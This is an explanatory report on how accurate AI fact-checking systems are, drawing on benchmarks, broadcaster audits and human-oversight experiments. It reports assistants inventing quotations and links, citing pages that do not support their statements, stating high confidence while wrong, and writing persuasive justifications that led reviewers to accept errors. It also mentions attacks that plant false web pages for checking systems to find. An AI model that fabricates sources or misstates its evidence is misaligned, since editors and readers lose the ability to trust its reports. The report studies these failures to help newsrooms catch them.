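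Combining the models doesn't appear to be more accurate than using the best one alone. When Hobbs and Hinson asked the slower model once about each of 2,992 sampled statements, it scored 79.6%. The full system scored 80.0% on the same sample, a difference well within the margin of error. The full system does add a stored record of each model's answer, which a reviewer can inspect. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore. They have published the system's answer to every statement, so anyone can check the score, but nobody else can rerun the test because they keep the names of the three models secret.

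Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara of how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a document. The rates for the latest general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Writing a faithful summary is a different task from checking one, but these figures are a reason not to assume that a newer model makes fewer errors of this kind.

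### When the AI has to find the evidence

Most scores for systems that search for their own evidence come from the AVeriTeC dataset. A system that always answered "refuted" would be correct on 61% of the claims in the portion researchers usually use.

ClaimCheck, the system that checked the governor's unemployment claim in the first section, judged 76.4% of claims correctly in 2025. Putta and colleagues blocked every page that appeared after the claim, so ClaimCheck couldn't find the published fact-check. Its small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 52% without any evidence, less than it would have scored by always answering "refuted".

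Chen and colleagues reported in October 2026 that AI agents judged claims more accurately when given AFP's fact-checking methods as instruction files. On 491 AVeriTeC claims, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 74.8%, and that of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much newer model, rose from 73.9% to 76.9%. GPT-4o gained only 0.4 points when it was given AFP's original guidelines instead of a version rewritten as step-by-step procedures. Most of the benefit came from better searches.

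In one example, the claim was that US Supreme Court justice Amy Coney Barrett had made a remark at her confirmation hearing about her seven children and stupid questions. Without AFP's methods, the agent found that Barrett had held up a blank notepad and took this as proof that she had said it. With them, the agent searched for the quote itself, found no primary source and correctly answered "refuted".

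Macro F1 is much lower in the same tests, at 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.48 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even with AFP's methods. A system can have an accuracy of 75% and a macro F1 of 0.50 if it does well on "refuted" and "supported" but poorly on the two rare verdicts, "conflicting evidence" and "not enough evidence". Newsrooms often need the most help with claims that fall under those two verdicts.

Chen and colleagues also tested models on the open web, using 199 claims from November 2023 onward and again allowing only pages older than the claim. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.1%, and that of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, from 56.4% to 62.9%. Some of these claims came with images, which may be one reason the scores are lower than with AVeriTeC's fixed store of documents. Still, this test is closer to how a journalist checks a fresh claim, and the best system was wrong more than a third of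 the time.

A verdict can be right by luck or after a poor search. Lin and colleagues therefore scored each stage separately in FactArena, a comparison that appeared in January 2026. They tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 complicated claims from two research collections. Each model split the claim into parts, summarised the evidence and gave a verdict with reasons. Four of the models then compared the results in pairs, excluding their own, and chose the better one each time. Lin and colleagues turned the wins and losses into ratings like those used in chess.

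The share of correct verdicts ranged from 34.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 66.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are low partly because each model's initial evidence was the title and short extract of a single Google result. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fourth overall despite having the most correct verdicts. OpenAI's o3 ranked first with 65.0% correct, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked second with 55.1%.

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure. That is fair, but the overall ranking is also flawed because it depends on which answers the judging models preferred. On 100 comparisons, the models' joint choice matched that of human experts 75% of the time. The models could prefer a persuasive argument for the wrong verdict, which would do an editor more harm than a clumsy one.

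*Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists, covers somewhat newer models. When they could search the web, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of factual questions correctly, GPT-5 77.7% and Claude Opus 4.5 73.2%. On separate questions that they had to answer from memory, they scored 76.4%, 55.8% and 30.6%. The benchmark tests how well models answer questions, such as who won an election. Judging a claim is usually harder because the claim may be partly right or misleading.

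### Larger models and repeated checks

If one model isn't good enough, an outlet could pay for a larger one, ask the same one several times, or have several models work on each claim. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues compared these options in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026). Each of 300 AVeriTeC claims came with the evidence that human annotators had collected for it, mixed with passages about other claims, so the models didn't have to search. The researchers chose the claims so that 35% were "refuted" and 35% were "supported", which means always giving the same verdict would have scored no more than 35%.

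Qwen 3.5 9B was right on 186 of the 300 claims. It has 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size. The 27-billion version was right on 156 claims, and Google's 31-billion Gemma 4 on 157. The larger models scored lower without being worse at reading the evidence. The 27-billion model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, against 93 for the 9-billion model, but when it gave a definite verdict it was right 81% of the time, against 75% for the smaller one.

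When the 9-billion model was asked five times, with the passages in a different order each time, its majority verdict raised its score to 196. In the most elaborate arrangement, which Pavlíček and colleagues call a Tribunal, two models proposed quotations for and against the claim, another model judged what each quotation established, and a program worked out the verdict. Alone, the Tribunal was right on only 153 to 164 claims, depending on the models in it, because it abstained on almost half the claims. When its definite verdicts replaced those of the single 9-billion model, the total was 195, almost the same as for the majority vote and at a similar cost.

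These are small models, run with their reasoning switched off, and Pavlíček and colleagues wrote the prompt for the 9-billion-parameter one. A prompt suited to the large commercial models might close the gap, so the study doesn't show that they are worse than small ones. Putta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ClaimCheck, however. A version of Qwen3 eight times as large did no better, and OpenAI's o4-mini did worse, probably because they had tuned the prompt for Qwen3. An outlet that changes models should therefore retest its whole system, even when the new model is supposed to be better.

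The verdicts on 8% of the claims also switched between right and wrong from the single reading to the majority vote, although only the order of the passages had changed. A difference of three or four points between two systems can easily be noise of this kind.

### Why the scores differ so much

Measured accuracy depends partly on how many verdicts the model can choose from. DeVerna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Emma Hoes and colleagues, in which GPT-3 was right on nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when the only choices were true and false. With all six PolitiFact ratings, it matched between 10% and 47% of the claims, depending on the rating. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two verdicts and about 17% with six. A six-way test also counts all mismatches equally, so when PolitiFact chose "pants on fire", answering "false" is penalized as much as answering "true", though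 the second mistake is far more serious for a newsroom.

Accuracy is also hard to measure because the reference verdicts come from people, who disagree with one another. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* cites a preliminary study in which human fact-checkers agreed with one another on 64% of claims. An early 2025 version of Grok, the chatbot on X, agreed with them on about 55%. If two professionals match only 64% of the time, a system can't be expected to match either of them much more often, unless it learns that person's habits. Against that baseline, Grok was about nine points behind, a much smaller gap than the 45 points between its score and perfect agreement.

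Some disagreements are about how strict to be. For example, Pavlíček and colleagues used a claim that two named men had been jailed for eight months for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. The human annotators accepted this as support, as did the 9-billion model, while the larger Qwen model and Gemma answered "not enough information" and were marked wrong. Many editors would prefer the larger models' answer, because naming the wrong person as a criminal is a serious libel.

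Chen and colleagues describe a similar case, involving a claim that 52% of Nigeria's population lived in urban areas. The closest independent figure was 53.5%, for a later year. Using AFP's stricter methods, the agent would accept only a figure from the right year and received no credit.

Professional fact-checkers can also be wrong. Caulfield, whose overnight photo checks support the most optimistic view of AI fact-checking, describes a dispute about the order of prizes at the Nobel ceremony. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, put physics first, but a respected fact-checking organisation had found otherwise. Caulfield checked the event's agenda and then a video of the ceremony, and found that physics was first. A benchmark built on that organisation's verdicts would have marked Grokipedia's correct answer as an error.

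Scores also depend on whether the answer is already online. GPT-4o with web search scored 74.6% on AVeriTeC in 2025, but Putta and colleagues found that it often retrieved the fact-checks that the test's verdicts came from. A model may also have seen the test during training. Lin and colleagues took 85 claims that all 16 of their models had judged correctly and reversed their meaning, so that a true claim became false. Average accuracy fell from 100% to 68%. Reversed claims may be harder to judge, but Lin and colleagues think some of the originals may have been in the models' training data.

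A newsroom can reasonably handle an old claim by finding an existing fact-check. New claims are harder to judge in the first hours, when nobody has checked them and the reporting may be incomplete. DeVerna and colleagues didn't test models on such claims, but they expect that models might do worse on them.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used the most recent claims of any of these tests. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard reported asking chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. NPR wrote in its headline that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". However, the test did not cover breaking news, because the stories were up to eight months old and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one. NPR used those fact-checks to mark the answers.

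Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its own articles on them. Once the articles were online, Grok and one Gemini model used them to say correctly that some AI-generated pictures of the Earth weren't real. Two other Gemini models kept giving the wrong answer, so a chatbot can repeat an error after a correction is published, even when another model from the same company uses the correction.

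Tests like Full Fact's may make AI look less reliable than benchmarks do, because fact-checkers mostly work on claims that are false, new and spreading, and they remember the answers that went wrong. Their examples prove that certain errors happen but not how often, because nobody counted the ordinary questions that the same chatbot got right. A benchmark gives an error rate, but for a particular mix of claims that may be very different from a newsroom's.

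Accuracy rates from small tests are also imprecise. Abels (2023), in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, tested ChatGPT on 40 PolitiFact claims, and it matched PolitiFact's rating half the time. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 35% to 65%. To measure its own system's accuracy, an outlet would have to record every claim it ran through the system over several weeks, including the dull ones, and have someone check them all without seeing the AI's verdicts. With 200 claims and an accuracy of around 75%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. The result would apply only until the model changed.

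## What kinds of mistakes does it make?

An editor who knows that a system gets a quarter of its verdicts wrong also needs to know what kinds of mistakes to look for. The system may have changed the claim's meaning, missed the evidence, misread it, cited a page that doesn't contain it, or given a verdict when it should have abstained. These mistakes happen at different steps, and some are much easier to spot than others.

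### What journalists found in 2,709 answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest collections of such mistakes. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They told each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own.

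At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by accuracy problems (20%) and missing context (14%), so the 45% includes answers with no significant accuracy problem. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. Without it, the overall sourcing figure would be about 18%.

These assistants answer questions rather than judge claims, but they search, read and cite much as an open-web checker does. The versions are old, since ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running 2.5 Flash. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later.

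The EBU (2025) hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round appears to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures in July 2026. The percentages shouldn't be read as current error rates, but the examples are still a good guide to how things go wrong.

### Splitting the claim

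A system that checks each claim in a sentence separately can miss a false connection between true claims. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Copilot's answer linked the argument about the salute to Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump, as if one had led to the other. Musk did resign, and people did argue about the salute, so a system that checked those two statements separately would find support for both and accept the sentence.

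Splitting a claim into parts can also make a true claim look false or stale. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) cites a study by Sternlicht and colleagues in which a model dismissed a new combination of ideas because it had found each idea in a separate paper.

Splitting a claim into parts gives the system more chances to make a mistake, even when the split preserves the claim's meaning. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 5% of true statements and counts a claim as supported only if every part is. A true claim with five parts then has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of being wrongly marked unsupported, if the mistakes are independent. It is hard to say how often splitting changes the meaning of real news sentences, because most benchmarks score only the final verdict.

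### Evidence that is missing or out of date

ChatGPT's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle on 28 May 2025 named Pope Francis as the leader of the Roman Catholic Church, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave a Dutch broadcaster the same answer, even though its reply included the date of Francis's death.

A model can be out of date because its training ended before the event. A web search doesn't always fix this, because it may return an old page or the model may fail to use the information on a new one. Copilot's answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006. In May 2025, Gemini described Trump's re-election as a possibility, even though the White House page it cited had the correct information.

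Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the same problem from a longer test. For ten weeks, staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old figures or policies as current. Others applied a rule from one part of the United Kingdom to all four nations. The evidence behind those answers is real and recent but about the wrong place, which is easy to miss when the source page says "the UK government" throughout.

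**Breaking news.** Evidence changes fastest in the first days of a story, when search results are also most mixed. The EBU and BBC found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the answers they collected to "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", compared with 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Yle's journalists noticed that assistants often combined articles published at different times. When a death toll rises every day, an assistant can quote an article that was accurate when it was published and still give the wrong number. The test took place two months after the earthquake, so old articles were still causing errors after the story had settled.

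Pictures and video are also hard to check because there may be no reliable account of them yet. According to Full Fact, Grok identified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

**Languages other than English.** *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a test of six commercial chatbots, including Grok 4, on current news from six of the BBC's regional services. The chatbots did worse on questions in Hindi. Only one of the six services publishes in English, yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia came first. A chatbot that answers a question about Indian news from English pages may miss the local reporting or pick up a different figure.

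Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so this problem is not limited to small languages. It is probably worse in small languages, where there is less for a search to find. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne complained that assistants relied heavily on Wikipedia and that the Ukrainian edition often contains errors. An outlet that works in a small language should test the system in that language, with local claims, because an English benchmark score is poor evidence of how well it will work there.

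Anyone can also try to mislead a system by publishing false pages for it to find. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) demonstrated this with simulated searches. However, the chatbots in NPR's test debunked most of the foreign propaganda put to them.

### Evidence the system has but overlooks

A system may have the right document and still get the answer wrong, particularly if the document is long or sits among many others. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving five open models a claim and the evidence needed to judge it, padded with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The total length ranged from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (word fragments), or up to roughly 12,000 English words. They also placed the evidence at eleven different positions, from the beginning of the text to the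 end.

Accuracy generally fell as the text grew, and it was lowest when the evidence was in the middle. On one set of claims, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 82% of the time when given only the evidence, but 52% of the time when the evidence was halfway through the longest text. Guessing would have scored about 50%. When the evidence came first, the model's accuracy never fell below 69%. The larger and newer Qwen3-32B did much better, scoring between 76% and 83% with the evidence in the middle. Putting the key passage first, or cutting the irrelevant pages, takes a newsroom almost no effort.

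Those are modest models reading fairly short texts. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave a harder version of the task to six companies' leading models in September 2026. Each model used search tools to answer 41 questions, three times each, from a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. The folder held only the documents that contained the answer in the "clean" condition, and the whole collection in the "buried" one.

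| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, buried | Ran out of searches, buried | Wrong without running out, buried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | 82.9% | 78.9% | 20% | 9.8% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.4% | 77.9% | 55% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 89.4% | 80.5% | 0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen 3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 87.0% | 74.0% | 0% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85.2% | 67.5% | 0% | 32.5% |
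| Muse-Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 82.9% | 74.0% | 3% | 25.2% |

Every model scored lower with the whole collection, by 4 to 18 points, but they failed in different ways. Fable 5 used up its permitted searches on more than half the buried questions and then had to answer with what it had. Gemini 3.1 Pro never ran out of searches but still answered almost a third of the questions wrong. Gemini's pattern is worse for a newsroom, because a checker can at least spot an exhausted search if the log records it.

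The models were much less accurate when a question depended on more documents. Sánchez gives the example of whether a fund may buy more of something it already holds. The answer depends on which version of the fund's rules was in force that day, the clause that limits the size of any one holding, and the fund's value at the end of the month. None of the three documents mentions the others. The models correctly answered 92% to 100% of questions that needed two linked look-ups, even in the full collection. With five look-ups, they were right 38% to 71% of the time, though only seven questions needed that many. Reporters who use AI to search leaked files or court records are asking it to do much the same kind of work.

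The size of the drop is uncertain. Sánchez's scoring program didn't use exact matching, and an audit found that several conclusions depended on the program. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. The test doesn't establish whether a model failed to find a document or found it and misread it, and these problems would need different remedies. GPT-6 and Gemini 4 have come out since the test.

### Statements the source doesn't support

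Sometimes the system finds the right source but writes something that isn't in it. The model may fill a gap from its training data, merge two facts, or choose a word that shifts the meaning. Asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that those on Canada and Mexico covered goods "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited describes the tariffs as punishment for not doing enough against fentanyl trafficking.

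Smaller errors can matter as much. ChatGPT told the BBC that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while his appeal was still under way. The journalist who reviewed the answer called it unfair to the police and thought it would have led to a formal complaint.

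The best regular measurement is Vectara's leaderboard, the source of the October 2026 rates of 6.5% to 19.2% for the newest models. Vectara has each model summarise a set of articles that it keeps private. The rate is the share of summaries containing unsupported material. According to Hobbs and Hinson, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Vectara uses software to count unsupported statements, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes its work, reports that automated detectors still struggle to identify them. Small differences between models therefore mean little. An unsupported statement may also be true. If a model adds a politician's correct age to a summary of an article that doesn't mention it, the summary contains no factual error, but a journalist still has to find a source for the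 age.

### Wrong and invented quotations and citations

In the EBU and BBC study, 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation had a significant problem with the quotation. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least.

The assistants made up some quotations and reworded others. When the BBC asked about a strike by Birmingham's refuse workers, Perplexity quoted the union leader Sharon Graham as complaining of "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". Graham had said "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". The meaning is close, so a model that compares meanings might well accept the reworded version. An ordinary text search is better for checking quotations because it looks for the exact words in the source. It won't catch a correct quotation attributed to the wrong speaker, as when ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky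 with a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko.

Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all sometimes cited pages that didn't exist, using plausible links. Some of the links appeared to be on the broadcasters' own sites, and Norway's NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles. More often, the cited page existed but didn't contain the statement. Yle called such references "ceremonial citations". The Swiss broadcaster SRF checked a detailed ChatGPT answer about China's exports and found that many of its numbers were in neither of the two sources it cited.

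A long list of sources doesn't show that an answer is well supported. Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine links in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. One was about abolishing first-class train seats, and another was about a 2012 mumps outbreak.

Courts have seen many of these errors. Hobbs and Hinson cite Damien Charlotin's public database, which listed 2,292 court cases involving AI-fabricated or suspect content by November 2026. This count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings lawyers wrote with AI and got right.

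### A verdict where abstention was right

The four assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's earlier round. The EBU and BBC also cite NewsGuard, which found that chatbots' non-response rate on its questions fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, as the chatbots gained web search. Research by OpenAI suggests that chatbots rarely decline because training and testing usually reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, as an exam does when a blank answer earns nothing.

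When Yle asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, the response was that they hadn't been and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

A subtler version of this mistake is to treat a lack of coverage as evidence that something didn't happen. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster's website about Musk and a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. ClaimCheck's instruction to treat a claim without a credible source as refuted would cause the same kind of mistake whenever the search was poor.

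A model's stated confidence doesn't help much in spotting these cases. Sánchez also ran a quiz in which models read values off pictures of charts and tables and rated their confidence out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rating was 97.8, but it was right 84.3% of the time, while Fable 5's average was 89.3 and it was right 97.1% of the time.

Models sometimes abstain when they don't need to, as the larger ones did in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues. This wastes a checker's time but doesn't give anyone a false verdict.

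### Claims that something is a first

Press releases often make claims like "the first hospital in Europe to offer the treatment," which are hard to check because no single document can confirm them. The checker has to search thoroughly for an earlier example, which would refute the claim, and be willing to draw a conclusion from finding none.

Zyskind tested AI systems on a closely related task, judging whether anyone has already researched a question. The 40 test questions came from papers newly accepted at a conference on language models. The papers had appeared after the models' training, and Zyskind kept them out of the search results, so the correct answer was always that the question was still open. GPT-6 Astra got this right for 98% of the questions when it had to answer yes or no. When Zyskind asked in the ordinary way, it plainly described the question as open in only 8% of its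 answers. In most of the others, it acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having answered most of it. The other five systems, from OpenAI and Anthropic, also had a gap of at least 30 points between the two ways of asking.

The mistake came in writing the answer, after the models had made their judgement. In one case GPT-6 Sol began its answer "Yes—substantially", although it had separately judged that the answer was no and put the probability that someone had already done the work at 30%. When a question had been studied, the models reported this plainly in 88% to 100% of answers.

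In a newsroom, a true claim that something is a "first" may therefore come back sounding doubtful, and the editor may weaken or cut it. Buying a better model may not help. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but also had larger gaps. Building the answer from the model's yes-or-no judgement and a separate check of each cited paper raised Astra's share of plain answers from 8% to 95%. Just asking for the judgement first helped much less.

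Research papers are easier to search than records of hospital treatments or local elections, and reviewers had already judged the questions to be new. A system could easily do worse on the hospital's claim, and could also judge it wrongly because the earlier case was reported only in Portuguese.

### When the same model writes and checks

If a model drafts an article and then checks it, the check may repeat whatever produced an error in the draft, because false information from training is still there and the same search terms return the same pages. Suppose two checks each catch 80% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of errors get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% do. Any real pair will fall somewhere in between, and an outlet can't tell where from the two catch rates alone.

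The nearest evidence suggests that a model can catch many of its own mistakes if it has to open the source again. In Zyskind's experiments, the models had often overstated how closely a cited paper matched the question. When Zyskind then asked them in a separate check to compare the paper with the question, usually with its full text, they rejected 120 of 138 of their own wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

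That covers only one kind of mistake, though, where the source was already available. Rereading wouldn't help if the model had never found the fact or if the page itself was wrong. A checker that relies on memory, or sees only the draft and the first model's notes, is much less likely to catch mistakes.

Using a second company's model should help with errors of memory and reading. Hobbs and Hinson cite a test by Do Rosario and Atef on 495 statements in which two different kinds of model were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. A second model does little about errors in the sources. When Radio-Canada used ChatGPT, it misquoted Justin Trudeau as calling Trump's tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had called them "a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had reported something close to the misquotation, so two models from different companies could each search the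 web and return the same wrong words.

### What opening the source reveals

Anyone who opens the cited page will see at once that a link is dead or that the article is about mumps. Searching the page for a quotation takes a few seconds, and the date at the top would have revealed the problem with the bird flu answer. Satire takes slightly more attention. In an answer to Radio France, Perplexity repeated a satirical column's joke about arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla as if it were a report, but the column's page would probably have shown that it was satire. A reader could also have found the error about Merseyside Police in the cited article, but only by reading as far as the sentence about the appeal and comparing the order of events.

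Other errors are hard to catch even by reading the cited source carefully. The source may be out of date, such as a page that gives Tuesday's death toll when a ministry raised it on Thursday, or a clause from a set of fund rules that a newer version has replaced. A misquotation that several outlets have copied will look well sourced until somebody finds the recording. When a system splits a sentence into parts to check, each part can have a sound citation even though nothing supports the "because" between them.

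Some claims come with no source for a checker to open. In an answer about Vladimir Putin, Perplexity named five of his children without a citation, although other statements in the answer had citations. Canada's CBC pointed out that readers might take the names for CBC's own reporting. Sentences in a draft that the system never flagged also come with no source. To find these kinds of errors, a checker has to reread the original sentence to see what it claimed, then run a new search with different words and without the system's list of links.

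## Do human checkers catch the AI's mistakes?

In recent experiments, people missed about a fifth to two-thirds of the AI's wrong answers, depending on the kind of error and what the screen showed beside the answer. Most participants were members of the public recruited online, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well editors would do.

### Two kinds of overreliance

A checker can rely too much on AI by acting on wrong advice, or by missing an error because the software didn't flag it. Psychologists call these errors of commission and omission, terms that are older than language models. According to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, research on this over-reliance began in aviation and healthcare, where people had long worked with automated aids.

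Suppose the governor's sentence about unemployment appears in a newspaper's own draft. If the AI reads last year's table and wrongly marks the halving as refuted, and the editor cuts the sentence, the editor has made an error of commission. Missing the false ranking because the AI didn't flag it would be an error of omission. A tool that proposes verdicts mainly risks errors of commission, while one that lists doubtful sentences also risks errors of omission, because the list draws attention away from everything else. Errors of omission are harder to trace afterwards because the editor never made a decision about the sentence.

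The damage from a missing warning can be large. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* studied people who prescribed drugs with software that warns of mistakes. The software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was right and increased them by 86.6% when it was wrong. When it failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a comparison condition without the software, and most of the errors they missed were serious. An editor working from an AI's list of flags is in much the same position, although the prescribing software was not a language model.

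*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software security, also describes the opposite of overreliance, where people ignore a tool, often because it has raised too many false alarms. An outlet that tries to reduce overreliance can end up with editors who dismiss correct flags.

### Explanations, verdicts and evidence

People accept more or fewer of an AI's wrong answers depending on what it shows beside them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had taken from three science articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had deliberately made 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the last saw a short explanation by a language model.

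| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

The last row can be calculated from the two above it, given that 30% of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, and the gaps could be due to chance. Accuracy hides the problem because people with explanations accepted nearly all of the right answers as well as most of the wrong ones. Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 70%. The groups differed most on answers that summarised or listed several points, which take the most reading to check.

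People who saw explanations also trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than people who saw the full article did, with ratings of 5.4 and 4.1 on a seven-point scale. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted their paragraphs or articles.

Irons and colleagues told the model that wrote the explanations to justify each answer, although it sometimes pointed out the mistake anyway. A model with neutral instructions would probably mislead fewer people, but many fact-checking systems similarly write a paragraph supporting their own verdict.

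*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of an AI's output cause overreliance. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and they asked participants to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. In ten experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 people, the researchers showed participants different parts of this output, or none of it. The main results come from 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was low and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

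Without help, people judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Seeing the search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%. No other form of help produced a reliable gain.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why. With quotations and search results, people's accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On those it had judged wrongly, they scored 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% people scored without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to between 84% and 86% where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, people did significantly worse than with no help. A verdict with a confidence score did similar harm. A verdict on its own also lowered accuracy, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance. People may find a bare verdict easier to doubt than one that comes with reasons or a percentage.

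The researchers had warned participants in several places that the summary and evidence could be misleading and that the verdict could be wrong. Participants still relied too much on the AI, so an outlet shouldn't expect much from putting "AI can make mistakes" at the top of its tool.

Explanations did less harm in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that showed 208 people claims from fact-checking sites, each with an AI verdict. Half the verdicts were wrong. For each claim, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They used 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the correct ones, and explanations made no reliable difference to either figure.

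The most likely reason is that the evidence was easy to reach. The two documents behind each verdict were one click away on the same page as the claim, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier experiments that linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. A newsroom tool that displays the relevant passage next to the sentence should therefore get more editors to read it than one that supplies a link. But explanations still discouraged participants from reading the evidence. Among those who had no explanation, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

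Newer models have not removed the problem. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information...* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots that ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and cited sources. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called a true headline true. Trust rose by less, between 0.27 and 0.45 points, when the chatbot wrongly called a false headline true. If editors react the same way, a chatbot is more likely to sway them when it wrongly calls a true claim false than when it wrongly calls a false claim true.

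Researchers had seen the pattern with older models. Si and colleagues titled their 2023 paper *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Jain and colleagues cite it as evidence that showing people retrieved documents avoids overreliance. In 2024, DeVerna and colleagues found that ChatGPT's fact-checks did not necessarily make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. As He and colleagues note, that version of ChatGPT labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true, so its advice was poor. Current models are much better, so people have fewer mistakes to catch, but that doesn't make people better at catching them.

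### Do people and AI do better together?

People can rely too much on AI and still be more accurate with it than without it. *CANDY* (2025), a test of language models on Chinese misinformation, found that a model's help raised people's accuracy at every level of education. On claims from after 2023, the model alone was right 71% of the time. People who used it were right 74.3% to 82.7% of the time, depending on their education, and 76.7% to 86.7% when they also had web search. Average accuracy can rise even when people accept many of the model's mistakes, if the model is right often enough.

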